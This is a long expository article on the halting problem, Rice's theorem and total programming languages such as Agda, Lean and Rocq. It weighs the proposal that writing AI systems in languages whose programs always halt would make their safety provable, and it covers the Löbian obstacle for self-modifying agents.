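# Total programming languages and AI safety: what guaranteed termination can and cannot prove

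## The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In a total programming language, every program that passes the language's checks finishes on every input. Most everyday languages, including Python and C, do not guarantee this, so a programmer can write a loop that never ends. Total languages such as Agda and Rocq prevent this by restricting what programmers can write. Mathematicians and software engineers use them mainly to write proofs that a computer can check.

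The halting problem is to determine whether a given program eventually stops. No general method can solve it, and Rice's theorem extends this result to almost every question about what programs compute. An AI system is a program, so no general method exists for checking whether an arbitrary AI system behaves well. But both results concern languages whose programs may run forever. Some therefore propose writing AI systems in a language whose programs always stop, reasoning that the impossibility results would no longer apply and engineers could then show that the system is safe.

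In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) defend a version of this argument. They assume there is a judge function, a program that takes an AI system's input and output and decides whether the output is acceptable. They use Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary AI model, whether its outputs will always pass, and they propose that developers build only models that reach a final state after finitely many steps. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that a guarantee for one finite system that halts does not carry over to the system after it modifies itself.

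The proposal depends on two inferences. The first is that because every program stops, the theorems no longer apply. The second is that because no theorem forbids a proof of safety, such a proof is feasible. Judging either inference requires knowing exactly what the theorems rule out and which features of programs their proofs use.

### Programs, functions and decisions

A program is a finite text in some fixed language, and an input is a finite string of symbols. Since a program's text is itself a string, one program can take another as its input, as compilers do. The theory idealises by putting no limit on memory or running time.

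A program run on an input either stops and returns an output or runs forever. It therefore computes a partial function, which may have no output for some inputs. For example, a program that halves even numbers and loops forever on odd ones computes a partial function with no output for odd numbers. A partial function that has an output for every input is called total. Two programs compute the same function if they run forever on the same inputs and return the same outputs on all others, however different their code.

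A yes-or-no question about infinitely many cases is decidable if one algorithm answers every case correctly and always finishes. For example, whether a program's text contains the word *while* is decidable, because a computer can read the text to its end. A question is semi-decidable if some algorithm confirms every "yes" in finite time but may run forever when the answer is "no". If a question and its opposite are both semi-decidable, then the question is decidable, because a computer can alternate between steps of the two confirming algorithms until one finishes, as one of them must.

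### The halting problem

The halting problem is the problem of deciding, for any given program and input, whether the program eventually stops. It is semi-decidable because we can run the program and report "yes" when it stops. But if it has not stopped after a century, we cannot conclude that it never will, because it might stop at the next step.

To see that the problem is not decidable, suppose that someone has written a program H that solves it. H takes the text of a program and an input, always finishes, and always answers correctly, either "stops" or "runs forever". Using H, write a new program D:

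1. Take a program text p as input.
2. Run H to find out whether p stops when it receives its own text as input.
3. If H answers "stops", go into an endless loop. If H answers "runs forever", stop at once.

D is an ordinary program made of H and a few extra lines, so we can run it on its own text. At step 2, H must then return an answer about whether D stops on that input. If the answer is "stops", D enters its endless loop. If the answer is "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right, so no such H exists.

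The same few lines defeat H whether it simulates programs, searches for proofs or consults a neural network. But the construction does require H to give a definite answer every time. A program that may reply "don't know" avoids the contradiction, because if it gives that reply for D, it is not wrong, whatever D does.

The argument goes back to a paper Alan Turing published in January 1937. Turing studied related questions, such as whether a machine ever prints a given symbol, and never used the word "halt". The logician Martin Davis seems to have named the halting problem in lectures in 1952.

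Whether a program runs forever is therefore not even semi-decidable. If it were, the side-by-side method would decide halting.

The proposal for AI is right about the halting problem for programs written in a total language. Step 3 of D needs an endless loop, which nobody can write in such a language, so nobody can write D in it. Always answering "stops" trivially solves the halting problem for these programs.

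### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved the more general result in his doctoral dissertation of 1951. Let P be a property that a program may have or lack. Rice's theorem puts two conditions on P:

- P is semantic: whenever two programs compute the same partial function, either both have P or neither does.
- P is non-trivial: at least one program has P, and at least one lacks it.

If P meets both conditions, then no algorithm decides, for all programs of a general-purpose language, whether a program has P. (A general-purpose language, in this sense, is one that can express any computation a Turing machine, Turing's abstract model of a computer, can carry out.)

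| Property of a program | Semantic? | Non-trivial? | Decidable for all programs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns 0 on every input | yes | yes | no |
| Stops on input 0 | yes | yes | no |
| Contains an if-statement | no | yes | yes, by reading the text |
| Stops on input 0 within five steps | no | yes | yes, by running five steps |
| Computes the same function as some program | yes | no | yes, the answer is always "yes" |

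On most accounts, safety belongs with the first two rows. Gumbau Mezquita contrasts safety, which concerns what a system does, with a limit of 100 states on a machine's description, which anyone can check by counting. Melo and colleagues list among their semantic properties whether a neural network ever reaches a certain internal state, but Rice's theorem as stated does not cover that question, because two programs can return identical outputs while passing through different internal states. The question is still undecidable. Any program can be altered to enter a chosen state just before it would have stopped, and never otherwise, so a method for deciding whether programs reach that state would also solve the halting problem.

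The standard proof shows that an algorithm for deciding P would also solve the halting problem. It starts from a program that never returns anything, whatever the input; call it Loop. Assume that Loop lacks P. Since P is non-trivial, some program G has P. Now suppose that an algorithm R decides P, and that someone wants to know whether a program *a* stops on an input *x*. Write a program T that does the following with any input *n*:

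1. Run *a* on *x*, and throw the result away.
2. Run G on *n*, and return what G returns.

If *a* stops on *x*, then T always reaches step 2 and computes the same function as G. Since P is semantic, T has P. If *a* runs forever on *x*, then T never gets past step 1, so, like Loop, it returns nothing on any input and lacks P. R's answer about whether T has P therefore settles whether *a* stops on *x*. This requires only writing out T's text, which always finishes, and not running T. R would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

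For example, let P be "returns the square of its input". Then G is any squaring program, and T runs *a* on *x* before it squares *n*. T is a correct squaring program exactly when *a* stops on *x*, so a method that could always tell whether a program squares its input could also be used to tell whether any program stops on a given input.

If Loop does have P, the same argument works for the opposite property, "lacks P", because an algorithm that decides either property also decides the other if you swap its answers. Safety properties usually fall under this case. For example, Loop has the property "returns no harmful output" because it never returns anything. The proof in Melo and colleagues omits the swap and assumes that a model that never answers lacks the property, but this is easy to fix and the theorem still holds.

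Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that correctly answers both yes and no for every program, but one that confirms every yes often exists. Suppose a judge function always finishes and decides whether an output is acceptable. Then "this program returns an unacceptable output on some input" is semi-decidable. A search can run the program for one step on the first input, then for two steps on each of the first two inputs, and so on, passing every output to the judge. The search will eventually find an unacceptable output if one exists. Otherwise it runs forever, so finding none after any finite time doesn't prove that the program is harmless.

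The proof of Rice's theorem depends on Loop and on the possibility that T hangs at step 1. In a total language, Loop doesn't exist and step 1 always finishes, so the proof fails. This helps the AI proposal less than it may seem to, because other proofs show that some semantic properties are undecidable even when every program stops.

### Every program and one program

Both theorems deny that one algorithm can handle all programs. They do not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program stops, or that it behaves well. Here is a program that plainly stops:

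```
def countdown(n):        # n is a whole number, 0 or more
    while n > 0:
        n = n - 1
```

Each pass through the loop lowers n by one, and the loop ends when n reaches 0, so the program stops after exactly n passes. This argument covers infinitely many inputs without running the program. Most termination proofs work the same way, by finding a quantity that falls at every step and cannot fall forever.

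The next program is barely longer:

```
def collatz(n):          # n is a whole number, 1 or more
    while n != 1:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            n = n // 2
        else:
            n = 3 * n + 1
```

It halves even numbers, and it triples odd numbers and adds one. Starting from 6, the values run 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, and the program stops. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and reaches a maximum of 9,232. Since n sometimes rises, the countdown argument does not work for n, and nobody has found another quantity for which it does. The Collatz conjecture, which Lothar Collatz posed in 1937, is that the program stops for every starting value.

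Computers have confirmed the Collatz conjecture for every starting value up to 2.36 × 10²¹, but no one has proved it in general. *Exploring Collatz Dynamics with Human-LLM Collaboration*, a March 2026 preprint, treats the conjecture as open and describes a theorem of Terence Tao as the strongest analytic result so far. Roughly, Tao showed that for any bound that grows with the starting value, however slowly, almost all sequences eventually drop below it. The preprint reduces the conjecture to a single unproved statement. A manuscript by Lech Mazur on ProofAtlas, a website for machine-checked mathematics, gives a partial result in its September 6, 2026 version: a positive fraction of starting values n reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps, where ln is the natural logarithm. A computer has checked the formal proof, but the site's acceptance review is still open. Even if the result stands, it would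 not prove the full conjecture, which the site lists as open.

Mathematicians do not know whether the Collatz program stops for every starting number, but Turing's theorem is not the reason. The question has a single yes-or-no answer, so either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly. Undecidability arises only when a single algorithm must handle infinitely many programs. Certifying one AI system is likewise a question about a single program. A proof may be easy or very hard to find, and Rice's theorem does not determine which.

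However, for any consistent axiom system strong enough for arithmetic, some programs always stop even though the system cannot prove that they do. One example is a program that, on input n, checks the first n proofs in the system and loops forever if any of them ends in a contradiction. If the system is consistent, the program stops on every input. Proving this within the system would also prove the system's own consistency, and Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no such system can do that. A stronger system may be able to prove that this program always stops, but there will be other programs that always stop for which it cannot. Such programs are contrived, and nothing suggests that ordinary software resembles them.

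Automatic termination provers are subject to the same limits. A prover that never wrongly certifies a program must fail on infinitely many programs that do stop, either by running forever or by answering "don't know". Engineers can tolerate these failures as long as they are rare among the programs people actually write. Microsoft's T2 prover, for instance, could prove automatically that certain routines in Windows device drivers always return.

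In principle, the theorems do not prevent us from deciding whether a machine with finite memory halts. If such a machine is deterministic and receives no outside input, it must eventually stop or return to an earlier configuration, after which it repeats itself forever. One could therefore decide halting for any real computer by running it until it stops or repeats a configuration. But a memory of one million bits allows 2^1,000,000 configurations, a number with about 300,000 digits, so the wait could be impractically long.

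### One input and every input

Whether a program halts on every input is a harder question, in a precise sense, than whether it halts on one given input. A finite run can confirm that a program halts on one input, but no finite number of runs can confirm that it halts on every input, because there are infinitely many.

For any program *a* and input *x*, we can write a program S that, on input *n*, runs *a* on *x* for *n* steps. If *a* has stopped by then, S loops forever; otherwise S returns 0. S therefore stops on every input exactly when *a* never stops on *x*. If an algorithm could confirm that a program stops on every input whenever that is true, it could also confirm that a program runs forever on a given input whenever that is true. No algorithm can do the latter, so stopping on every input is not even semi-decidable.

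No algorithm can confirm every case in which a program fails to stop on some input, either. A program that ignores its own input and runs *a* on *x* fails to stop on some input exactly when *a* runs forever on *x*. An algorithm that confirmed every such failure could therefore confirm every case of a program running forever, which is impossible.

Even a hypothetical device that solved the halting problem could not decide whether an arbitrary program halts on every input. One could use the device to check inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on until one turns up on which the program runs forever, but if the program always halts, this search never ends. Computability theorists have proved that no other way of using the device would work for every program.

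A total language does not solve this harder problem either. Its checker accepts a program only if the code shows a reason for stopping that fits the checker's rules, such as a quantity that decreases on every pass. It would reject the Collatz loop as written above, even if that loop always stops.

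## How a total language guarantees that every program stops, and what that costs

The compiler of a total language accepts only programs in certain forms that always stop, because no algorithm can work out whether an arbitrary program stops. It rejects everything else, including some programs that would have stopped. Designers of these languages therefore try to make the accepted forms broad enough for ordinary work.

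David Turner, who created the functional language Miranda, set out such a design in the 1990s. A functional program is a set of equations, and the computer runs it by replacing left-hand sides with right-hand sides until nothing remains to replace. Turner's *Elementary Strong Functional Programming* (1995) pointed out that some familiar laws of mathematics fail in the functional languages of the time. If e is an expression for a whole number, e − e should equal 0, but if computing e never finishes, neither does computing e − e. The logical "and" also has four versions, which differ in what they return when one side never finishes. If every computation finishes, e − e is always 0, there is only one "and", and the order of evaluation cannot change the result. Turner's *Total Functional Programming* (2004) argued that partial functions damage functional programming more than most people recognise,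 and again proposed a language without them.

### Recursion on smaller parts

Purely functional languages have no loops of the kind in the countdown program. Instead, a function repeats a step by calling itself, which programmers call recursion. This function computes the length of a list:

```
length []          = 0
length (x :: rest) = 1 + length rest
```

Here `[]` is the empty list, and `x :: rest` is a list whose first element is x, followed by a shorter list called rest. So length [7, 4, 9] becomes 1 + length [4, 9], then 1 + 1 + length [9], then 1 + 1 + 1 + length [], which is 3. Each call receives a list with one element fewer, and since every list is finite, the calls must reach the empty list. (Total languages keep infinite sequences, which programs meant to run forever need, in a separate kind of data with its own rules.)

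The compiler checks this by confirming that `rest`, the input of the inner call, is a piece of the pattern `x :: rest` on the left, so it doesn't need to reason about lengths. Programmers call this kind of recursion structural recursion. The check is decidable because it only examines the program's text. If a programmer writes `length (x :: rest) = 1 + length (x :: rest)` by mistake, the compiler rejects it.

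A function must also have a definition for every case. This one halves a whole number and rounds down:

```
half 0       = 0
half 1       = 0
half (n + 2) = 1 + half n
```

Without the second line, half 5 would become 1 + half 3, then 1 + 1 + half 1, and then the computer would have no equation to apply. In most languages the program would crash. A crash ends the run without an output, so the function would be partial even though it never loops. In *Predicative analysis of structural recursion*, Abel and Altenkirch give two conditions for equations like these to define a total function. The patterns must cover every case without overlapping, and the recursion must be well-founded, meaning that no chain of calls can go on forever.

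Even these two conditions are not enough if programmers can define any type of data they like. Turner's example is a type he named `silly`:

```
data silly = Silly (silly -> nat)

f (Silly g) = g (Silly g)
```

A value of type `silly` is a wrapper around a function that takes a `silly` value and returns a natural number (a whole number from 0 up). The function f takes the wrapper off and applies the function inside to the original value. It does not call itself, so there is no recursion to check. But evaluating f (Silly f) applies f to Silly f, which is the same expression again, so the computation never ends. Turner's rules therefore forbid a type whose definition uses the type itself as the input of a function. Agda, Rocq and Lean have a similar restriction.

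### A measure that decreases at every call

Structural recursion is less restrictive than it looks, but it sometimes forces the programmer to rewrite an algorithm. For example, fast exponentiation computes x^13 by repeated squaring, moving from the exponent 13 to 6, then 3, then 1. The number 6 is not a structural part of 13 in the way that 12 is, since the language builds 13 by adding 1 to 12. Turner therefore converts the exponent into a list of its binary digits and recurses on that list. Quicksort also has to be rewritten, because it splits a list into smaller and larger elements and sorts each group, and these groups are newly built lists, not pieces of the original. Turner replaces it with a tree-based sort that makes exactly the same comparisons. He estimated that about 80% of the algorithms programmers ordinarily write are already structurally recursive, and he conjectured that the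 others can be rewritten with no loss of speed.

He admitted that Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor was difficult to express naturally. The algorithm replaces a pair of numbers (a, b) with (b, remainder of a divided by b) until the second number is 0. For 48 and 18 the pairs are (48, 18), (18, 12), (12, 6) and (6, 0), so the answer is 6. A remainder is always smaller than the number we divide by, although it isn't a structural part of either number. The second number therefore falls at every call, just as n does in the countdown program. Programmers call a quantity that falls like this a measure.

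In Lean, a programmer can write the algorithm as follows:

```
def gcd (a b : Nat) : Nat :=
  if h : b = 0 then a
  else gcd b (a % b)
termination_by b
decreasing_by exact Nat.mod_lt a (Nat.pos_of_ne_zero h)
```

The symbol `%` means remainder. The `termination_by` line names the measure, b. The last line proves that the measure decreases. By hypothesis h, b is not 0, so it is positive, and a library theorem states that the remainder on division by a positive number is smaller than that number. If the programmer omits the last line, Lean searches for a proof automatically and rejects the definition if it finds none.

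This method needs no new rule beyond structural recursion. A number is accessible if every smaller number is accessible, so a proof that 18 is accessible contains proofs that 12, 6 and every other number below 18 are accessible. Lean can treat gcd as structurally recursive on that proof, because each call passes on a part of the proof it received. Turner knew that programmers could supply proofs like this, but he wanted a language for first-year students, in which programs and proofs stay separate. Agda, Rocq, Lean and Idris let programmers mix the two.

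According to *Size-based termination of higher-order rewriting*, the method of assigning a size that falls at every step is trivially complete, meaning that every program that always stops has a suitable measure. If each of the program's steps is fixed in advance, the number of steps remaining is such a measure. Knowing that a measure exists doesn't help us find it. If the Collatz conjecture is true, the number of passes remaining is a measure for the Collatz program, but a programmer must prove that the program stops before defining that number in a total language.

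### Exits from the checker

Hyvernat (2024), in *The Size-Change Principle for Mixed Inductive and Coinductive Types*, observes that a language that guarantees termination by limiting the form of recursion cannot be Turing-complete, meaning general-purpose in the strict sense. His examples include the core of Coq, now called Rocq. But programmers sometimes want to run a function whose termination they cannot prove or have not yet proved. All four languages allow this if the programmer marks where it happens.

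| Language | How a programmer supplies a measure | How a programmer skips the check | What happens to proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agda | Passes a proof of accessibility as an extra input | Marks the function `TERMINATING` | Proofs may use the function as if it had passed; the `--safe` option forbids the mark |
| Rocq | States the measure and proves that it falls | Switches off the check on recursion | Proofs may use the function; the command `Print Assumptions` lists it |
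| Lean | Writes `termination_by` | Marks the function `partial` | Proofs cannot use the function's equations |
| Idris | Uses a library for recursion on a measure | Marks the function `partial`, or wraps a call in `assert_total` | The compiler treats the wrapped call as total |

In Lean, for example, anyone can write the Collatz program as a `partial` function and run it. But Lean's logic then includes only that the function returns some value of the stated type, so nobody can prove anything interesting about it. According to *Uses of termination checking*, a comment by farnz (2025) on the Linux news site LWN, the Idris compiler evaluates total functions while checking a program and leaves partial functions until the program runs.

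Agda's `TERMINATING` mark is risky because it switches off the check on recursion. In a proof language, a program can serve as the proof of a statement, so without this check, a program that only calls itself could "prove" any statement, including that 1 equals 2. The guarantee of termination therefore covers a program only if neither its own code nor any library it uses bypasses the check without justification. The guarantee also applies only to an ideal machine, and a real one may run out of memory before the program finishes.

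### An output for every input, but perhaps an arbitrary one

Turner's first rule was that every basic operation must be total, and he accepted that this leads to "non-standard decisions", such as 0 / 0 = 0. Lean also defines n / 0 as 0 for every natural number n, and its mathematical library extends this to the real numbers. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0.

These definitions do not make Lean's logic inconsistent. Division in Lean agrees with ordinary division when the divisor is nonzero and returns 0 when it is zero. Laws that fail for a zero divisor need an extra condition, so the theorem that b × (a / b) = a for real numbers requires b to be nonzero. Some laws hold even when the divisor is zero. For example, Lean defines the remainder of 5 divided by 0 as 5, so the divisor times the quotient plus the remainder still equals the original number, since 0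 × 0 + 5 = 5.

A total function can return a result that misleads the people who use it. Suppose a hospital's program computes the average waiting time by dividing total minutes by the number of patients. On a day with no patients, a Python program would stop with an error, but a Lean program using natural numbers would return 0, the same result as on a day when nobody had to wait. The Lean function is total, but a manager reading the report couldn't tell the two days apart.

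Designers can avoid arbitrary values, though the alternatives are less convenient. Turner discusses the function that returns the first element of a list, which has no natural default for an empty list because the list might be of any type. He suggests that the function either return a result that may be "nothing" or take an extra input that supplies the value for the empty list. Languages such as Agda and Lean can instead require a proof that the list is not empty before anyone can call the function. This gives the strongest guarantee, but a programmer who cannot supply the proof has to test for the empty list and decide what to do.

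Default values also help only when a program can recognise the undefined case. A program can easily test whether a divisor is 0 and return a default, but no program can do the same for every program that would run forever, because detecting them all would require solving the halting problem.

### Stopping is not stopping soon

A total program can take longer than the age of the universe. The following one uses only loops whose number of passes the computer fixes on entering the loop, so it obviously stops:

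```
x = 1
repeat n times:
    repeat x times:
        x = x + 1
```

The inner loop doubles x, so the program ends with x equal to 2^n. For n = 300 this is about 2 × 10^90, and the program must count up to it one step at a time. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms.

For programs built from such loops, Meyer and Ritchie (1967) tried to make precise the idea that a program's complexity is apparent from its text. In a general-purpose language, no method can find a correct time limit for every program, because such a method would solve the halting problem. With counted loops, the depth of nesting gives a limit on the running time. This is an advantage, but the limit can be too large to be useful, even with only two nested loops, as in the program above.

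Total languages also allow much worse growth. The standard example is the Ackermann function, named after Wilhelm Ackermann, who published a version of it in 1928:

```
A(0, n)         = n + 1
A(m + 1, 0)     = A(m, 1)
A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n))
```

Every recursive call either lowers m or keeps m the same and lowers n. When m falls, n may jump to an enormous value, but n can then fall only finitely many times before m has to fall again. Since m can also fall only finitely many times, the recursion stops. The pair (m, n), ordered first by m and then by n, is therefore a valid measure for proving termination, though it gives no useful idea of how many calls there will be.

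A(2, n) is 2n + 3 and A(3, 3) is 61, but A(4, 1) is 65,533 and A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits. Only the first equation produces a larger number, and it adds just 1, so a computer that follows these equations needs a number of steps at least about as large as the answer.

Ackermann's function grows too fast for programs made of counted loops, but Turner explains that structural recursion can define it, because in a functional language a recursion can return a function as well as a number. Let A(m + 1, ·) be the function that takes n and applies A(m, ·) to the number 1 a total of n + 1 times. This is structural recursion on m, and it gives exactly the equations above. Turner cites Gödel's result that structural recursion of this kind can express every function whose totality is provable in ordinary first-order arithmetic. These include practically every function a programmer might want to compute,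 as well as many that no computer will ever finish computing.

Programmers who advertise that a language is not Turing-complete often have speed or predictability in mind. In *Primitive Recursive Functions For A Working Programmer*, matklad (2024) objects that the phrase has become a stand-in for various practically useful properties that have little to do with Turing-completeness. For example, programs in Dhall, a language for configuration files, always stop. But Dhall's built-in functions are enough to write the Ackermann function, so a short file can keep a computer busy practically forever. A guaranteed time limit requires much tighter restrictions on the language, or a counter that cuts the program off.

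### No interpreter for its own programs

An interpreter is a program that takes the text of another program and an input, and returns what that program would return. Programmers have written Python interpreters in Python. But it is impossible to write an interpreter for a total language in that same language, provided that the interpreter takes programs as ordinary data and the language can do simple arithmetic.

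Consider all programs in a total language that take one natural number and return another. Their texts are finite strings, so we can put them in a list and number them 0, 1, 2 and so on. Suppose that the language contains an interpreter u, where u(k, x) is the output of program number k on input x. Then we can write a new program in the same language:

```
diag(x) = u(x, x) + 1
```

Given x, diag returns 1 more than program number x returns on input x. If the list began with the four simple programs below, diag's first values would be those in the last row.

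| Program | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number 0: returns 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Number 1: returns x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Number 2: returns x² | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Number 3: returns 2x + 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| diag | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

So diag differs from program 0 on input 0, from program 1 on input 1, and so on down the list. But diag is itself a program in the language, so it has a number, say k. Then diag(k) = u(k, k) + 1, and u(k, k) is the output of program k on input k, which is diag(k). This gives diag(k) = diag(k) + 1, which is impossible for a natural number, so the language cannot contain u.

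In Python the same definition causes no contradiction. To compute diag(k), the computer must first compute diag(k), so it runs forever and never produces an output. The interpreter for a total language can be written in Python, and it stops on every valid program and input. Every total language therefore has at least one total function it cannot express, its own interpreter. If designers add that interpreter to the language as a new basic operation, they get a larger total language that lacks an interpreter for itself.

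For a long time, many people took this to mean that no total language could have a self-interpreter of any kind. *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* (Brown and Palsberg, 2016) constructs one for System F-omega, a small typed formal language in which every program finishes. This interpreter takes a different kind of input, a representation whose type depends on the type of the program it represents. A procedure outside the language produces the representation before the interpreter runs, and the interpreter turns it back into the program. To build diag, someone would have to give a program its own representation as input, and the type checker may reject that expression, which would prevent the contradiction.

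How much this achieves is open to question. *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* (Andrej Bauer, 2016) shows that Brown and Palsberg's definition allows a self-interpreter for practically any total language that can encode numbers and pairs. Bauer considered his construction an abuse of the definition and asked for a better one. He also thought Brown and Palsberg's interpreter has good structural properties that his lacks. In the comments, András Kovács observed that nothing inside the language shows whether a representation came from a program or is arbitrary data.

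Ding and Zhang (2024), in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, call Brown and Palsberg's program a typed self-recognizer because it recovers a program from its representation. They contrast it with everyday interpreters, which receive text, check the types and report an error if the text isn't a valid program. They argue that no interpreter of this kind can exist for F-omega. Since all program texts have the same type, a program can again receive its own text, and the old contradiction returns. Their proof also assumes a helper function that joins two pieces of program text, an assumption they would like to remove.

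Researchers also disagree about whether a total language can express a more ambitious program, one that evaluates programs in its own language step by step until it reaches a result. Verkleij concludes in the master's thesis *A Study In Meta* (2021) that such a self-evaluator is possible. Greg Brown states in *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose* that nobody has yet produced a self-reducer for a total language. The two may be using different definitions, as in the earlier dispute. Brown's solution is to limit the number of steps the program can take. An AI system written in a total language could likewise run any script it received as text, as long as it stopped after a fixed number of steps.

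### Some programs must be much longer

In *On the Size of Machines* (1967), the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that total languages also make some programs longer. For any total language L with basic arithmetic, and any computable amount of blow-up, L can express some function whose shortest program in L is longer than its shortest program in a general-purpose language by at least that amount.

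The proof uses the diagonal argument again. Take a blow-up of 2^m, and write the following general-purpose program Q, in which m is a fixed number:

1. List all programs in L of at most 2^m characters that turn a natural number into a natural number, and number them from 0.
2. On input x, if the list has a program number x, run it on x and return the result plus 1.
3. Otherwise, return 0.

Q always stops, because every program in L does. Its output differs from that of each program on the list for at least one input, so no program in L of 2^m characters or fewer computes the same function. L can still express this function, because Q returns something other than 0 for only finitely many inputs, and a programmer could, in principle, list those outputs in a table. Q consists of an interpreter for L, a routine that lists programs, and the digits of m, so it has fewer than m characters when m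 is large enough. If Q fits into 100,000 characters when m is 100,000, the shortest equivalent program in L has more than 2^100,000 characters, a number with about 30,000 digits.

Robert Harper explains why in *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014). A program in a total language must contain the proof that it stops, while a programmer using a general-purpose language can keep the proof elsewhere or leave it out. Q stops because all programs in L stop, and the programmer can rely on this fact without writing it into Q. L has no equally short way to build that reason into a program.

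It's unclear how much this matters in practice. Nobody could run Q for any interesting m, since it would have to list an astronomical number of programs, and nobody needs the function it computes. Turner's experience suggests that most ordinary algorithms can be written in a total language with little extra code. The theorem refutes the general claim that a total language gives up only the programs that loop, but it does not show that any useful program is affected.

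### A proof language cannot certify itself

Rocq, like Agda and Lean, is a proof language as well as a programming language. If Rocq is consistent, however, no proof written in Rocq can show that every program Rocq accepts will stop. Rocq checks each program before accepting it, but checking programs one at a time doesn't produce a single proof about all of them.

The lack of an interpreter helps explain why a total language cannot prove that all its own programs stop. In these languages, a proof that something exists can usually be run as a program that finds it. A proof, written in the language, that every valid program gives an output for every input could therefore be run on any program text and input to produce that output. It would be an interpreter for the language, and the diag argument shows that a total language cannot contain one.

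The other way is through Gödel's theorem on consistency. A proof language represents a false statement, such as 1 = 2, as a type with no values. A program of that type could never finish, because it would have no value to return. So if every program finishes, no program proves 1 = 2, and the language is consistent. This argument is easy to carry out in the language itself, so a proof in the language that all its programs finish would lead to a proof of its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

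Dan Doel raised this connection in a comment on Bauer's post, as a reason to doubt that a total language could evaluate its own programs. He then questioned his argument because Brown and Palsberg's interpreter exists, even though it seems to amount to a declaration that the language is consistent. This is probably possible because Gödel's theorem concerns a claim about all program texts, coded as ordinary data, and an interpreter for typed representations does not provide that claim.

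Mathematicians can still prove that all programs in such a language stop, but they need assumptions that the language lacks. The MetaCoq project, which verified a type checker for Coq in Coq, therefore assumed without proof that Coq's programs terminate. People have good grounds for accepting this assumption, but those grounds lie outside Coq.

The same limit affects an AI system that uses proofs to decide whether to build another AI system. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff consider an agent that acts only after proving, in some logic T, that the action serves its goal. The agent wants to replace itself with a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same logic. Since it cannot predict everything the successor will do, it has to reason that the successor will act only if T proves that the action is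 good, and that the action will therefore be good. This requires the agent to infer S from "T proves S" for any statement S that might come up. But by a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, if T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T proves S itself. If T proved this implication for every S, it would do so for 1 = 2, and so it would prove 1 = 2 and everything else. The agent can approve a successor with a weaker logic that T proves to be reliable, but that successor would need a still weaker logic for its own successor, and each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

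Termination does not remove this obstacle, because T could not prove its own soundness even if the agent and all its successors were total programs. The agent can check one finished successor in detail if the successor's behaviour is simple enough to prove things about. The difficulty begins when the successor will go on to approve programs that nobody has written yet. This case gives the strongest support to Gumbau Mezquita's objection that a guarantee for one halting system doesn't carry over once the system modifies itself.

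Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar showed one way to recover part of the missing principle in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015). They worked in HOL4, one of several proof assistants that use the logic HOL, and implemented a rule that goes from "HOL proves S" to S. The rule requires an added assumption from set theory, that a certain kind of extremely large infinite set exists. With this assumption they could build a model of HOL inside HOL and show that whatever HOL proves is true in the model. The rule does not violate Löb's theorem, because it covers only what HOL proves without the extra assumption. To support systems that replace themselves repeatedly, they assumed an infinite hierarchy of such sets. HOL cannot prove that these assumptions are true, or even consistent, so an engineer who relies on the result has to accept them on other grounds.

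## The difference between stopping, answering correctly and doing no harm

A run of a program can turn out in three ways. The program may never stop, it may stop with a right result, or it may stop with a wrong one. A total language removes only the possibility that the program never stops. (A crash also ends a run without a result, and total languages exclude crashes in the same way.)

In a post on a programmers' forum, user1138 complains that writings on AI safety reduce these three outcomes to two, halting and not halting. One reader asked in reply who had claimed that termination implies safety. The question is fair, since *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of their argument, relies not only on halting but also on building AI systems from operations already proved to be aligned. It is still worth working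 out how much halting contributes.

### Partial and total correctness

Whether a result is right depends on a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation for such statements. Programmers now call it a Hoare triple and usually write it like this:

```
{P} program {R}
```

P is a condition on the variables before the program runs, and R is a condition on them afterwards. The triple means that if P is true at the start and the program stops, then R is true at the end. For example, {x = 4} x = x + 1 {x = 5} is a true triple.

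A program that satisfies such a triple is partially correct. It is totally correct if, in addition, it stops whenever P is true at the start. Hoare's own example shows how much the difference matters. The program divides x by y by repeated subtraction, leaving the quotient in q and the remainder in r:

```
r = x
q = 0
while y <= r:
    r = r - y
    q = q + 1
```

For x = 17 and y = 5, r takes the values 17, 12, 7 and 2 while q counts up to 3, and 17 = 2 + 5 × 3. Hoare proved this triple for all natural numbers x and y:

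```
{true} program {r < y and x = r + y × q}
```

The condition "true" places no restriction on the inputs. The proof uses the invariant x = r + y × q, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. It holds at the start, when r = x and q = 0, and each pass preserves it because the pass subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The loop ends only when y <= r is false, which gives the other half of the final condition, r < y.

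If y is 0, subtracting it from r changes nothing, so the loop runs forever. Hoare's triple is still true, because it concerns only runs that stop. For the same reason, an endless loop satisfies every triple, including one whose final condition is 1 = 2. Hoare noted that his rules give no basis for proving that a program stops.

To make the division program totally correct, we have to add the starting condition y > 0. Then r falls on every pass and cannot fall below 0, so the loop must stop. *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* (2019) traces this way of proving termination to a remark by Robert Floyd in 1967. It also recounts that when Hoare later proved that a program called FIND stops, he needed new invariants beyond those he had used for partial correctness. Proving that a program stops and proving that its results are right can therefore be separate pieces of work.

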